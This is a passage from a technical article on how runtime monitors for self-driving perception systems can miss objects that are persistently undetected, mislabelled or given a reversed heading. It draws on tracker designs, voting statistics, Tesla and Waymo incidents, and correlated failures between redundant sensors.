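is true. If the perception system never reports a pedestrian, reported(o) is false for her and the rule holds whatever φ demands. This is vacuous satisfaction. A stricter φ makes no difference.

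If the perception system misses the only object on a road, a tester might notice that the rule had no objects to check. On a busy street, the rule still has, say, twenty other objects to check in every frame, and the log doesn't show that one was missed.

To catch a persistent miss, a rule has to start from the objects that are really there:

∀g ∈ G ∃r ∈ R: match(g, r)

A rule against missed objects requires a matching report for every real object. The monitor has the list of reported objects but not the list of real ones, so it needs a substitute for the second list. The lidar check built by Buerkle and colleagues uses occupied grid cells, and a map could serve for fixed objects such as traffic lights. The monitor still fails to detect a missed object if the substitute lacks it too, as with a pedestrian hidden from the lidar. An assessor should therefore check what "every" covers in each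 of a monitor's rules.

Measures of consistency have the same gap. Tung, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough*, compared what a detector finds in two successive video frames:

C = ( |G₁ ∩ G₂| − |M₁₂| − |M₂₁| ) / |G₁ ∩ G₂|

G₁ ∩ G₂ contains the labelled objects present in both frames. Of these, M₁₂ contains the objects that the detector found only in the first frame, and M₂₁ those it found only in the second. Four well-known detectors scored between 83.2 and 97.1 per cent on public tracking videos. Tung and colleagues illustrate that a detector that finds nothing scores 100 per cent, because it never finds an object in one frame and misses it in the other.

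Suppose two detectors each miss 10 per cent of objects in an average frame. The first misses objects at random and independently in each frame, so the chance that it finds an object in only one of two frames is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 per cent, and its consistency is 82 per cent. The second always misses the same tenth of the objects, so its consistency is 100 per cent. Tung and colleagues prefer steady errors because engineers can trace their cause more easily. That is reasonable in a laboratory with labelled recordings, but on the road only the first detector would set off a flicker alarm.

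### Never detected, lost, or detected too late

A perception system can detect a pedestrian in some frames and still fail to report her in time. In the following hypothetical example, she is in plain view for the five seconds before the car reaches her, and the car must start braking at least two seconds before it reaches her.

| Failure | When the object list includes her | Trace in the list | Earliest possible alarm |
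|---|---|---|---|
| Never detected | At no time | None | None |
| Lost | 5 to 3.5 seconds before | A track that ends in mid-view | About 3.5 seconds before, in time |
| Detected too late | From 1 second before | A track that begins close to the car | 1 second before, too late |

The lost pedestrian is the error a monitor is most likely to catch. PerceMon's rule about earlier detections would not help, but a developer can write the reverse rule, that an object reported in mid-view must still be reported in the next frame. However, this rule will raise a false alarm whenever someone walks behind a parked van, unless the monitor takes the van into account.

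If the car detects a pedestrian too late to avoid hitting her, the monitor raises its alarm only then, when she is already in the car's list of objects. The alarm is worth recording in tests but can't prevent the collision. For safety purposes, this is also a persistent miss, because she was missing from every frame captured while braking could still have helped.

A test team therefore has to set the braking deadline before it counts anything. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) covers such choices, including how to score a track that starts late. One of the evaluation methods it compares counts the frames before a late start as misses and also reports the average time a track takes to start. That average can be low even if a few tracks start dangerously late.

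### How trackers fill the gaps

Detectors often miss an object for a frame or two, and designers build trackers to tolerate this. When no new detection matches a track, the tracker predicts the object's current position and uses that prediction to continue the track. It deletes the track only after a set number of misses in a row.

*ALBIREO* (Taherin, Cano and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a system that saves energy on small onboard computers by running the detector only when it seems necessary. When the detector runs but finds no match for an object the system has already confirmed, a "flicker rescue" outputs a predicted box instead. It does this only if the last real detection had a confidence score of at least 0.5, and at most twice in a row.

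The table shows what this would do to ten invented frames. The system confirmed the cyclist before frame 1, and the detector never finds the pedestrian.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist, from the detector | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Cyclist, after the rescue | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
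| Pedestrian, from the detector | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Pedestrian, after the rescue | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |

The detector misses the cyclist in half the frames, but the rescue step fills those gaps by extending the cyclist's confirmed track. A monitor placed after this step receives an unbroken track, so the detector's misses don't trigger an alarm. The detector misses the pedestrian in every frame, so there is no confirmed track to extend and the pedestrian remains undetected.

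Taherin and colleagues tested the system on 200 dashcam clips, each about 40 seconds long, at five frames a second. With their main detector, the rescue supplied at least one box in 48.9 per cent of all frames, and in 61 per cent of the frames in which the detector ran. Some of those boxes presumably belonged to objects that had just gone out of sight, so the figures aren't a miss rate. The rescue raised average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 0.577 to 0.617. Longer rescues of five or eight frames made accuracy worse because boxes remained after the objects had moved.

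A monitor can avoid losing this evidence if it reads the detector's output directly, or if the tracker marks each box as detected or predicted. The confidence score would not be enough to tell the two kinds of box apart. When Taherin and colleagues measured accuracy, they gave every predicted box the score of the object's last real detection.

The same system could also miss objects persistently for another reason. When it is tracking nothing, a small classifier first checks whether the scene is empty, and the detector runs only if the classifier labels the scene as not empty. The system must run the detector at least once every 30 frames while it is tracking something, but this limit doesn't apply when it is tracking nothing. If the classifier keeps mistaking a road with one distant pedestrian for an empty one, the detector doesn't run and the system keeps missing her. Its designers make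 no safety-critical guarantees.

Trackers that estimate the probability that an object exists face a related problem. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe a distant car in the KITTI driving recordings that a lidar detector lost for three frames and then found again, probably because the car was far away and its black surfaces absorbed the laser light. Suppose the tracker was 99.9 per cent sure of the car beforehand and the detector misses a real car 5 per cent of the time. If misses are independent, three in a row reduce the probability that the car exists to

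0.05³ × 0.999 / (0.05³ × 0.999 + 0.001) ≈ 0.11

Motro and Ghosh consider independence unrealistic, because whatever hid the car in one frame is usually still there in the next. They added a hidden yes-or-no property, "detectable", which tends to persist from frame to frame. With it, the probability stays at 0.875, which is much closer to the truth, since the car was there all along. The gain in overall tracking accuracy was small, at most 1.3 percentage points across the three detector set-ups they tried. They also state that a tracker cannot "fix" missed detections.

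Tests of how well trackers bridge gaps in detection often exclude, by design, objects that are missed in every frame. *Towards Accurate State Estimation* (2025) selected KITTI objects that appear in at least 35 frames, removed their detections for the next 10 or 20 frames, and measured how well several trackers performed. It required the objects to reappear after the gap. The new tracker's scores fell by less than two points when the gap grew from 10 to 20 frames. This is a good result, but it applies only to objects that the detector finds both before and after the gap.

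### Nine misses in a row

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) gives an example in which the risk of a crash depends heavily on whether misses are independent. A car approaches a stopped car in its lane. The tracker loses the stopped car after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash.

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives this example, with numbers derived from a simulation and the physics of braking. The car drives at up to 40 kilometres an hour and processes ten frames a second. In the worst case, it stops braking 19.65 metres from the stopped car and speeds up. After 0.48 seconds, even emergency braking can't prevent the collision. That is five frames, and adding the tracker's nine gives 14.

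Suppose, as an illustration, that the detector misses the stopped car in 10 per cent of frames, independently each time. The probability of missing it in nine given frames in a row is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. Now suppose that one car in 1,000 has something about it that makes the detector miss it in every frame. If π is the share of such cars and p is the miss rate for all the others, the probability of missing a car in k given frames in a row is

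π + (1 − π) pᵏ

With π = 0.001 and p = 0.1:

| Misses in a row | All misses independent | One car in 1,000 missed throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1009 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 9 | 0.000000001 | 0.001 |
| 14 | 0.00000000000001 | 0.001 |

The first row shows what a test team measures by counting missed frames, and the two cases are almost the same there. By nine misses, they differ by a factor of a million. A longer grace period in the tracker reduces pᵏ but does not change π, so the risk stays at one in 1,000 however long the grace period is.

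Misses can make the calculation wrong even if they don't last for the whole encounter. If the detector misses an object in 10 per cent of frames overall but has an 80 per cent chance of missing it again in the frame after a miss (another invented figure), the probability of nine misses in a row is 0.1 × 0.8⁸, or about 1.7 per cent.

Salay and colleagues did assume independence when they calculated the risk for the lidar detector PointPillars. It missed the car ahead in 5.2 per cent of 1,479 frames from uncrowded scenes and 4.5 per cent of 67 frames from crowded ones. They added a margin for sampling error, which raised the rates to 6.7 and 11 per cent. They then calculated the probability of at least 14 misses in the 55 frames of the longest approach, and weighted it by how common each kind of scene is. The result was about one in 10,000 approaches. Nearly 90 per cent of that came from the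 crowded scenes, where the margin was wide because there were few frames.

If one stopped car in 1,000 were invisible to this detector, the figure would be about 11 times higher. The measured frame miss rate would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points, well below the sampling margin of 1.5 points for uncrowded scenes, so the test could not have revealed the increase. Salay and colleagues note that errors caused by rain may well be independent, while errors caused by a car's reflective surface will recur in every frame, and that an unusual car missed once is likely to be missed from then on. They propose a separate calculation for unusual cars.

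The count of 14 also assumes that the tracker has already found the stopped car. If the detector has never found it, there is no track, so the nine-frame grace period doesn't apply. By the same braking figures, a car at full speed should start braking about 34.7 metres away to stop comfortably, and from about 21.6 metres even emergency braking can't stop it in time. The car covers the distance between those two points in 1.2 seconds, so about 12 missed frames are enough to make braking too late. The time a tracker needs to confirm a new object lowers that number further.

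Salvi and colleagues built a monitor that learns the conditions in which a detector tends to miss objects. Their safety calculation doesn't assume independence. They take the detector's frame-level rate of hazardous misses, about 23 per cent in the conditions they allow, and treat every miss as a crash. This is very cautious about brief misses, and it also covers persistent ones, because the share of objects missed in every frame can't exceed the average share of frames missed. But a bound of 23 per cent is too loose to distinguish a case where one in five objects is missed in every frame from one where one in a million is.

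### Counting objects instead of frames

Measuring persistent misses directly requires labelled recordings and counting misses separately for each object. A test team first lists every real object that mattered to the car's safety and marks the period in which the car needed to know about it. The team then checks the detector's output for each object, before any tracker has filled in the gaps, and notes the longest run of misses and the time of the first detection. Repeating this check on the tracker's output shows which gaps the tracker closes.

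The most informative plot shows run length on the horizontal axis and, on the vertical axis, the number of objects whose longest run of misses was at least that long. The table gives rounded expected values for two invented detectors and 1,000 objects, each of which matters for 50 frames. Both detectors miss objects in 10 per cent of frames. Detector A's misses are independent, while detector B misses the same five objects in all 50 frames and the others slightly less often than A does.

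| Longest run of misses | Objects, detector A | Objects, detector B |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 frame | 995 | 993 |
| At least 3 frames | about 40 | about 40 |
| At least 5 frames | 0 | 5 |
| At least 9 frames | 0 | 5 |
| All 50 frames | 0 | 5 |

Detector A's curve drops to zero, but Detector B's levels off at five because it missed five objects in every frame. Someone should look at each of the five recordings, because if the objects share a feature, such as a wheelchair or a dark coat at night, the detector may be missing many more like them.

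Few published evaluations report how long a detector misses an object without a break. Most give frame-level accuracy and tracking scores, from which readers cannot work out the length of each run of misses. *Following the Flow* (2026), a paper on detecting small objects with event cameras (sensors that record changes in brightness instead of whole images), reports the longest run of misses for each target and the average length of unbroken detection.

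The consistency score of Tung and colleagues does allow a rough estimate when the miss rate is also known. Over a long recording, objects go from found to missed about as often as from missed to found, so each kind of change makes up about (1 − C)/2 of the pairs. If p is the miss rate, the chance that the detector finds a missed object in the next frame is about

(1 − C) / 2p

With a hypothetical miss rate of 20 per cent and a consistency of 95 per cent, the chance that a miss is followed by a detection in the next frame is 0.05/0.4, or 12.5 per cent, and the average run of misses lasts eight frames. If misses were independent, the chance would be 80 per cent. The calculation can show that misses cluster, but an average of eight could come from many runs of about that length or from a mixture of very short runs and a few that never end.

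When a test finds no persistent misses at all, the number of objects determines how much the result is worth. If the true share of persistently missed objects is q, the probability of finding none among n independent objects is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that still gives this outcome a 5 per cent chance satisfies

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Zero persistent misses among 100 objects therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is below about 3 per cent. If the true rate were one in 1,000, a test with 100 objects would find nothing about nine times out of ten. Getting the bound down to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 objects, and one persistent miss among 100 would raise the bound to about 4.7 per cent.

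More frames of the same objects don't lower the bound. If each of the 100 objects appears in 50 frames, the test has 5,000 labelled detections, but putting n = 5,000 into the formula gives 0.06 per cent, which is fifty times too low. The ten KITTI scenes that Motro and Ghosh used to test their tracker contain 8,307 labels but only 281 different vehicles. A detector with no persistent misses on those scenes would have a bound of about 1.1 per cent, or 0.04 per cent if the tester wrongly counted labels instead of vehicles.

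A sample of 3,000 objects may provide less evidence than 3,000 independent tests. Forty cars parked in one street under the same low sun are close to a single test of that condition, and 3,000 ordinary cars provide almost no evidence about an overturned lorry. It makes sense to calculate a separate bound for each type of object and condition that the hazard analysis names, and a safety case that cites the rate should give the number of objects used to calculate each bound.

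The labels can also miss objects. If annotators work by correcting the detector's own boxes, they may overlook the same pedestrian that the detector missed, and the count of missed objects will then leave that pedestrian out. At least part of the test set needs an independent reference, meaning evidence about the scene that doesn't pass through the component being monitored and is unlikely to fail with it. Examples are a survey of the site or actors whose positions the testers know.

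### Tesla crashes in poor visibility

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating Tesla crashes in which a monitor may have failed to warn the driver of conditions that impaired the perception system. The cars were using Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras and requires the driver to supervise it. Tesla began to phase out radar in 2021 and introduced a "degradation detection system", which is supposed to warn the driver when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras.

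In October 2024, after four reported crashes, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD, PE24031, covering an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, in March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver to poor camera performance until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions with late or absent warnings. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

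The summary doesn't show how many of those vehicles FSD lost and how many it never detected. The difference matters for a consistency-based monitor because only a vehicle that was detected and then lost leaves a track, which ends in the car's path. But the crashes can't be treated as a test of such a monitor. Tesla's system detects degraded visibility, but its design is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it also compares perception outputs with each other. If it estimates visibility from the same camera images that the detector uses, glare could impair both.

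The nine crashes don't give a failure rate, because the summary doesn't count the drives in which the system warned in time, and NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the degradation detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, for the maximum distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and for the time between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it and the driver receiving an alert. It also asked Tesla to describe any reduced-visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise.

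## Checking for objects that keep a wrong class or direction of travel

An object with the wrong class is at least in the object list, so the monitor's rules apply to it. But if its class is wrong in every frame, the class never changes, so it passes the rule against changes of class, just as a constant position offset passes a motion check. With four possible classes, four constant label sequences pass this rule, and three of them are wrong for any given object.

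Rules about confidence don't help much either. Hekmatnejad and colleagues propose one that forbids an object's class probability from falling by more than a tenth within two seconds unless the frame rate drops, but a wrong label with a steady probability still passes.

### How a wrong label becomes a wrong prediction

Planning software has to predict where other road users will be in the next few seconds, and the prediction usually depends on their class. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives an example using the prediction program Trajectron++. The program predicted a narrow range of paths for a correctly labeled car, but a much wider range when the same car was labeled "pedestrian". This widening can suddenly change the self-driving car's plan.

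Labelling a pedestrian as a car is probably more dangerous. Some motion models for cars assume that a vehicle can't move sideways, which Ivanovic and colleagues point out is too restrictive for pedestrians. Such a model would rule out a sideways step into the road by a pedestrian standing at the kerb. In their recordings, the perception system gave the label "car" to a pedestrian who was waiting to cross right beside the self-driving car.

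A vehicle's heading, the direction its front points, also matters. *Uncertainty-Aware Vehicle Orientation Estimation for Joint Detection-Prediction Models* (Cui, Chou and colleagues, 2020) explains that the front and back of a vehicle can look alike to a lidar, especially at a distance. Movement usually shows which end is the front, but it can't help when a car is parked and is misleading when a car is reversing.

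Suppose a car is waiting in a side road and the system reports its heading as the opposite of the true one. The car pulls out, accelerating at 2 metres per second squared. After two seconds it has moved 4 metres forward, but a prediction based on the reversed heading puts it 4 metres back, an error of 8 metres. Before the car moved, its reported position, speed and class were correct and its reported heading was steady. Once it moves, it appears to be reversing, as a car leaving a parking space might. A monitor could rule out reversing at 15 metres per second, but not at 2 metres per second.

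Standard accuracy scores do not reveal this error. Average precision depends on how well the predicted and true boxes overlap, so a reversed box still counts as correct, as Cui and colleagues note. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes a score that accounts for objects' movement while the detector is computing. In its example with a 200-millisecond delay, reversing a vehicle's heading lowers the score to zero if the vehicle is moving, but leaves it at a perfect 1.0 if the vehicle is almost stationary.

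Cui and colleagues tested their method on the nuScenes driving recordings. Its average heading error was 9.6 degrees, or 1.7 degrees when front-back confusions are ignored. If full reversals account for the whole difference, about 4.5 per cent of the detected vehicles had a reversed heading. The average error for moving vehicles was only 2.2 degrees, so most of the reversed vehicles must have been standing still. The method also outputs a probability that the heading is reversed, which a planner could use to prepare for both directions. However, that probability comes from the same network as the heading.

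### Majority voting over 15 frames

Developers often stabilize class labels by taking a majority vote across frames. In the model assertions of Kang and colleagues, for example, if a track's class changes, the default correction replaces the less common labels with the most common one.

*Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) explains that a majority vote of several classifiers makes fewer errors than a single classifier if each is wrong less than half the time and their errors are independent. If all the classifiers are wrong about the same examples, the vote is wrong exactly as often as a single classifier. The same arithmetic applies to several frames voting on one object.

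An unusual object can break the first condition. In this illustrative example, the system has two possible labels for a cargo tricycle, "cyclist" and "car", and picks the right one in 40 per cent of frames, independently each time. A vote over 15 frames is wrong if at most seven of them are right:

P(wrong) = Σₖ₌₀⁷ C(15, k) · 0.4ᵏ · 0.6¹⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.79

Here C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 15. The vote raises the chance of a wrong label from 60 to 79 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other invented objects and shows how often the label changes from one frame to the next. The last column assumes that the system repeats the vote in every frame, using the latest 15 frames.

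| Frames with the right class | Voted class wrong | Label changes before voting | Label changes after voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 18% | 0.003% |
| 60% | 21% | 48% | 7.6% |
| 40% | 79% | 48% | 7.6% |
| 20% | 99.6% | 32% | 0.3% |

Voting is very effective for ordinary objects, but it makes the tricycle's label worse and removes most of the evidence that something is wrong. At ten frames a second, the label changes nearly five times a second without voting and less than once a second with it. A strict rule against any change would still catch many such tracks if they lasted several seconds, but a rule that tolerates an occasional change would miss most of them. If the system votes once, on the first 15 frames, and then keeps the result, the label never changes. Waiting for more frames makes the label even less accurate, and a vote over 45 frames is wrong about 91 per cent of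 the time.

The rows for 60 and 40 per cent have the same rates of change, so a monitor that counts changes can detect that a label is unsettled but not whether the majority label is right. Detecting unsettled labels is still useful, provided the monitor reads the labels before the vote.

Kang and colleagues also improved their detectors by retraining them on corrected outputs. But when most of an object's labels are wrong, the correction overwrites the right ones. The tricycle's "cyclist" frames would all become "car", and the next version of the detector would be trained on those labels.

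### Real errors last longer than the vote

Errors in successive images are probably not independent. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, tested voting on German traffic signs, using series of ten images taken as a car approached a sign. They added realistic rain, darkness, dirt and other defects, most of which stayed the same throughout a series. The network misread 7.89 per cent of the single images. Voting lowered the average error rate to 5.57 per cent. By the tenth image the rate with voting was 3.69 per cent, partly because the sign looks larger as the car gets closer.

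If the errors had been independent and had occurred at the average rate, a vote over ten images would have been wrong less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The measured error rate was more than 30 times higher. Groß and colleagues attribute this to conditions that stay constant or change slowly, which repeatedly cause the same mistake.

In recordings from Lyft's self-driving cars, Ivanovic and colleagues found that 2.1 per cent of road users changed class at least once, most often to or from "unknown". A majority vote over five frames, or half a second, corrected only 1 to 3 per cent of these cases. The remaining 97.9 per cent of road users never changed class, but the count does not show how many of them had the wrong class throughout.

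Multiplying probabilities is riskier than counting votes. *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026) multiplies the class probabilities from successive frames and rescales them to add up to 1, assuming that the frames are independent given the true class. Suppose a classifier gives the tricycle a 70 per cent probability of being a car and 30 per cent of being a cyclist in each of five frames. The combined odds are (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, which gives the wrong label a probability of 98.6 per cent.

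Groß and colleagues take a more careful approach by measuring how often the voted class is wrong, given features such as the share of images that agree with it. A stable wrong label gets the highest possible score on that feature, but the method doesn't treat agreement as proof. For the cases it rated most certain, about two-thirds of the total, it put the error rate at no more than 0.72 per cent, with 99.9 per cent confidence. A safety case can use a limit of this kind if the test conditions match those on the road.

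A tracker can hide changes of class even without a vote. *CORT* (2024) describes a tracker that compares new detections only with tracks of the same class. If the detector labels a car as a bus for one frame, the car's track records a missed detection and the tracker starts a tentative track for a bus. Neither track changes class, so a rule that follows track numbers raises no alarm. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume unique track numbers in their class rule, but they also show how to write rules that compare an object with whatever overlaps its earlier box. A class rule in that form could catch the switch from car to bus, but it would need more computation and would probably raise some false alarms in crowds.

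### Fixy and the search for unlikely tracks

Another approach compares a track with other objects of the same class instead of with its own past. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes Fixy, a system that does this for recordings. Fixy learns the usual box volumes and speeds for each class from existing labelled data. It converts a track's box volumes, speeds and number of observations into probabilities, then averages their logarithms to get a score. To find a detector's errors, it inverts the probabilities so that the least likely tracks come first.

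One test of Fixy used a lidar detector on five scenes from a public Lyft dataset. The researchers first removed every error that the flicker, appear and multibox assertions had found. They then checked Fixy's top ten candidates, and 82 per cent were real errors. The figure for uncertainty sampling, which picks predictions close to a confidence threshold, was 42 per cent. The detector's confidence in some of the errors that Fixy found was as high as 95 per cent. Flicker missed many of these tracks because they had no gaps, and appear missed them because they had more than two observations.

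This is good evidence that a track can pass simple consistency rules and still look statistically odd. It is weaker evidence about stable errors. In the example printed in the paper, the boxes overlap from frame to frame but don't match each other well, and the paper doesn't report how many errors kept one wrong class throughout. The 82 per cent figure is also a precision, based on at most 50 candidates. The Fixy study reports a recall of 75 per cent, but for another task, finding objects that human annotators had missed in one 15-second scene.

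Fixy can find a stable error only if the track looks unlikely for its reported class. The following hypothetical errors all last for the whole track.

| Real object | Reported as | Volume and speed for that class | Likely to stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Car | Far too small | Yes |
| E-scooter rider at 6 m/s | Pedestrian | Too fast | Yes |
| E-scooter rider waiting at a crossing | Pedestrian | Normal | No |
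| Lorry | Bus | Normal | No |
| Parked van | Van with heading reversed | Normal | No |

Rotating a box 180 degrees changes neither its volume nor its speed, so these features can't reveal a reversed heading. Adding features would help with some other cases. PercepGuard, a monitor designed to detect attacks, checks an object's class against its motion. But the classes that a detector confuses most persistently often look and move alike, which makes them the hardest for any such method to tell apart.

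The labelled data can have the same fault. If annotators had always labelled cargo tricycles as cars, a tricycle's volume would count as normal for a car. In the Lyft data, the researchers found labelling errors in 32 of 46 scenes.

### Waymo's collisions with a towed pickup

Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) describes how two of its driverless cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix, Arizona, on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was improperly towing the pickup backwards, with the pickup angled across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane. The tow truck kept going after the first collision, and the second car hit the pickup a few minutes later. Nobody was hurt, neither Waymo car had passengers, and the damage was minor.

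Waymo concluded that its software had predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. According to Waymo's formal filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned to one side, so it didn't follow directly behind the tow truck. The tow truck was driving straight along the turn lane while part of the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. Each Waymo car was moving in the same direction as the pickup, at a low relative speed. The recall covered 444 vehicles, and Waymo updated all of them between 20 December and 12 January.

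Waymo describes a motion prediction error and doesn't claim that the perception system gave the pickup a wrong class or heading. The system may have perceived both correctly, since a pickup that faces backwards while moving forwards can cause a prediction error even if the heading is right. The filing marks the cause and any warning as "not reported", and Waymo published nothing about how a monitor behaved. The case therefore isn't evidence that a consistency-based monitor failed.

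The two cars met the same unusual arrangement separately and both mispredicted it, which shows how steady such an error can be. A check for changes of class or heading would probably have missed the error, because the truck kept the same shape and angle. Comparing an object's heading with its actual direction of travel might have worked better, as might comparing each prediction with the object's actual position a second later. Both checks would also raise alarms when cars reverse normally or turn suddenly, so their value depends on how often that happens.

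### Scoring whole tracks and ranking the errors

Wrong classes, like misses, have to be counted per object, not per frame. The perception system that Ivanovic and colleagues used in Tokyo assigned the right class 96.8 per cent of the time, but that figure doesn't show whether any object had a wrong class throughout.

A test team starts from labelled recordings and matches each real object to a reported object by position alone. If the match also required the same class, a pedestrian reported as a lamp post would count as one missed pedestrian and one false lamp post, and the results would not show that one was mistaken for the other. The team should also keep following the real object when the tracker gives it a new number.

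For each object, the team then records the share of frames with the right class while the car needed to know it, the longest run of wrong labels, and the number of label changes before and after any voting. For vehicles, it does the same with heading, counting an error of more than 90 degrees as a reversal. Direction of travel needs a separate score because it differs from heading when a vehicle is towed or reversing. The test should also include parked vehicles, because their headings are the most likely to be wrong.

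The team then lists every confusion that lasts for that whole period. Some will be harmless, so the team ranks them by their effect on driving. It runs the planning software twice on each recording, once with the reported class or heading and once with the correct one, and measures how close each planned path comes to the object's real path. The example below uses invented numbers for a test with 4,000 objects.

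| Error lasting the whole track | Objects | Closest gap with correct data (m) | Closest gap with reported data (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian reported as lamp post | 1 | 1.8 | 0 (collision) |
| Cyclist reported as pedestrian | 6 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Parked car with heading reversed | 24 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Lorry reported as bus | 31 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Here the most common error has no effect and the rarest causes a collision. When several objects have the same error, the table should give the worst case, because an average could hide one collision among twenty harmless passes. People in a recording don't react to the new plan, so a simulator is better for close encounters.

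If a rare error doesn't appear in the recordings, the team can create it artificially. For example, they can change a correctly perceived cyclist's class to "pedestrian" in every frame, then run the planner and the monitor on the result. This shows how much harm the error could do and whether the monitor would raise an alarm in time, but not how often the detector makes the mistake.

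## Measuring errors shared by redundant sensors and models

A stable wrong label never conflicts with an object's earlier labels, but it may conflict with the output of a second channel. A channel is either a sensor and the software that turns its data into a list of objects, or one of several models that process the same data. Comparing channels is useful only if they rarely make the same mistake at the same time, and a test team can measure how often they do.

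### What a comparison can detect

A fuller version of the camera-lidar check by Kang and colleagues would raise an alarm if a box from either sensor has no partner, or if two overlapping boxes differ too much in class or position. For a pedestrian standing at the kerb, the possible results include:

| Camera reports | Lidar reports | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Pedestrian | No alarm, correctly |
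| Pedestrian | Nothing | Alarm |
| Car | Lamp post | Alarm |
| Lamp post | Lamp post | No alarm, error missed |
| Nothing | Nothing | No alarm, error missed |

In the third row, both channels are wrong in different ways, so the monitor still raises an alarm. When both channels miss the pedestrian, they both report nothing, so their outputs always agree and the monitor raises no alarm.

With two channels, an alarm doesn't show which one is wrong. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* uses a model in which engineers can be sure of identifying the faulty modules only if fewer than half of all the modules are faulty, so identifying one faulty module takes at least three modules. Vehicles can also share an error. Two Waymo cars, for example, both mispredicted the movement of the same towed pickup.

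### Where shared errors come from

Cameras, lidars and radars don't fully duplicate each other. A lidar can't read the colour of a traffic light, for example, so a car with all three may have only one kind of sensor that can do a particular job. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) therefore recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers instead of by the number of sensors. Even where two channels can do the same job, they may fail together for several reasons, which the hypothetical examples below illustrate.

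| Cause | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Same physical condition | Fog hides a pedestrian from the camera and the lidar | Repeat the scene in clear air |
| Training data or labels | Both models learned from recordings that label cargo tricycles as cars | Retrain one model on data that another team collected and labelled |
| Architecture | Two networks of similar design both lose small, distant objects | Replace one with a network of a different design |
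| Upstream component | A wrong mounting position shifts both lists of objects | Insert a known error upstream and check whether both lists change |
| Hard object | An overturned lorry looks unfamiliar from every angle | Check whether both still fail after all the other changes |

Upstream faults are easy to overlook because the sensors still work properly. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that a calibration fault can shift positions while each sensor appears healthy, and a software fault can freeze or delay frames before the system merges them.

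### The joint failure formula

Let pA and pB be the probabilities that channels A and B fail on an object, and pAB the probability that both fail on it. If the failures are independent, pAB = pA pB. The covariance of the two failures, pAB − pA pB, measures how far they are from independence, and dividing it by the two standard deviations gives their correlation r. Rearranging for pAB gives

pAB = pA pB + r √( pA(1 − pA) pB(1 − pB) )

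If each channel fails on 1 per cent of objects and the failures are independent, both channels fail on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of objects. A correlation of 0.1 between the failures adds 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00099 to that fraction, nearly ten times its original value.

| Correlation r | Probability that both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 (1 in 10,000) | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 2 times |
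| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 11 times |
| 0.5 | 0.0051 | 51 times |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 times |

Channel B usually fails 1 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.1, which would be small in many fields, it fails about 11 per cent of the time when channel A fails.

The correlation can also mislead when the channels have different failure rates. If A fails on 1 per cent of objects and B on 10 per cent, r can't exceed 0.30, and it reaches that value only if B fails every time A does. A reader who saw "0.30" might think the overlap was only moderate. Reporting pAB next to r is safer.

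### The argument for separate channels

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) argues that if redundant systems failed independently, developers could validate each one with about 10⁵ examples instead of 10⁹. If two independent channels each fail about once in 32,000 cases, both will fail together about once in a billion. By the rule of three, a developer can demonstrate this failure rate with about 95,000 failure-free cases per channel, but testing the pair directly would take three billion.

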